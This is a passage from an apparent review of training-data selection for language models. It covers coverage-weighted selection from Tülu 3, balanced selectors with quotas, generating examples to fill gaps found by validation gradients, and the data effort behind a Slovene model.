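Cui and colleagues' method doesn't need a validation set. It gives an example credit for each concept it covers, but less credit as more of the chosen examples cover the same concept. The method chose 50,000 of the 939,000 Tülu 3 demonstrations, and models trained on them did better on average than models trained on a random subset, the full dataset or the examples chosen by any other selector tested. Cui and colleagues warn that a method that rewards novelty can place a high value on both rare examples and noisy ones, so they multiply each example's contribution by a quality score. This brings back any bias in that score. For instance, their scorer gave short conversations higher scores, so they had to add quotas for length.

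BIDS, cluster selection and attribute matching, the balanced selectors described earlier, also discourage redundancy or imbalance without labels for groups of users. None of them guarantees a minimum for a particular group, so a team that knows which groups it wants to protect should combine them with quotas.

### When the pool has nothing to keep

Weights, quotas and coverage scores can't recover examples that nobody collected. Zhao and colleagues look for such gaps by checking which parts of the validation gradient the selected examples can't reproduce. They then have a model write new examples and keep those that best fill the gap. Adding ten improved the results slightly, but adding all the candidates made the model worse than adding none. The method also needs validation examples of whatever is missing, so somebody has to know about the gap first.

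Covering a whole language takes much more work. Vreš and colleagues estimate that the available collections contain about 40 billion tokens of authentic Slovene text, compared with the 30 trillion used to train Llama 4. They scanned library and university documents, translated English data, and used commercial models to write Slovene instructions and answers. The models covered topics unevenly when none were assigned, so the team drew up 20 categories with 30 subtopics each. The resulting model did better in Slovene than the version of Gemma 3 they started from. They had only 459 safety examples, all written by people, and no suitable preference data in Slovene, so they replaced preference training with more demonstrations.
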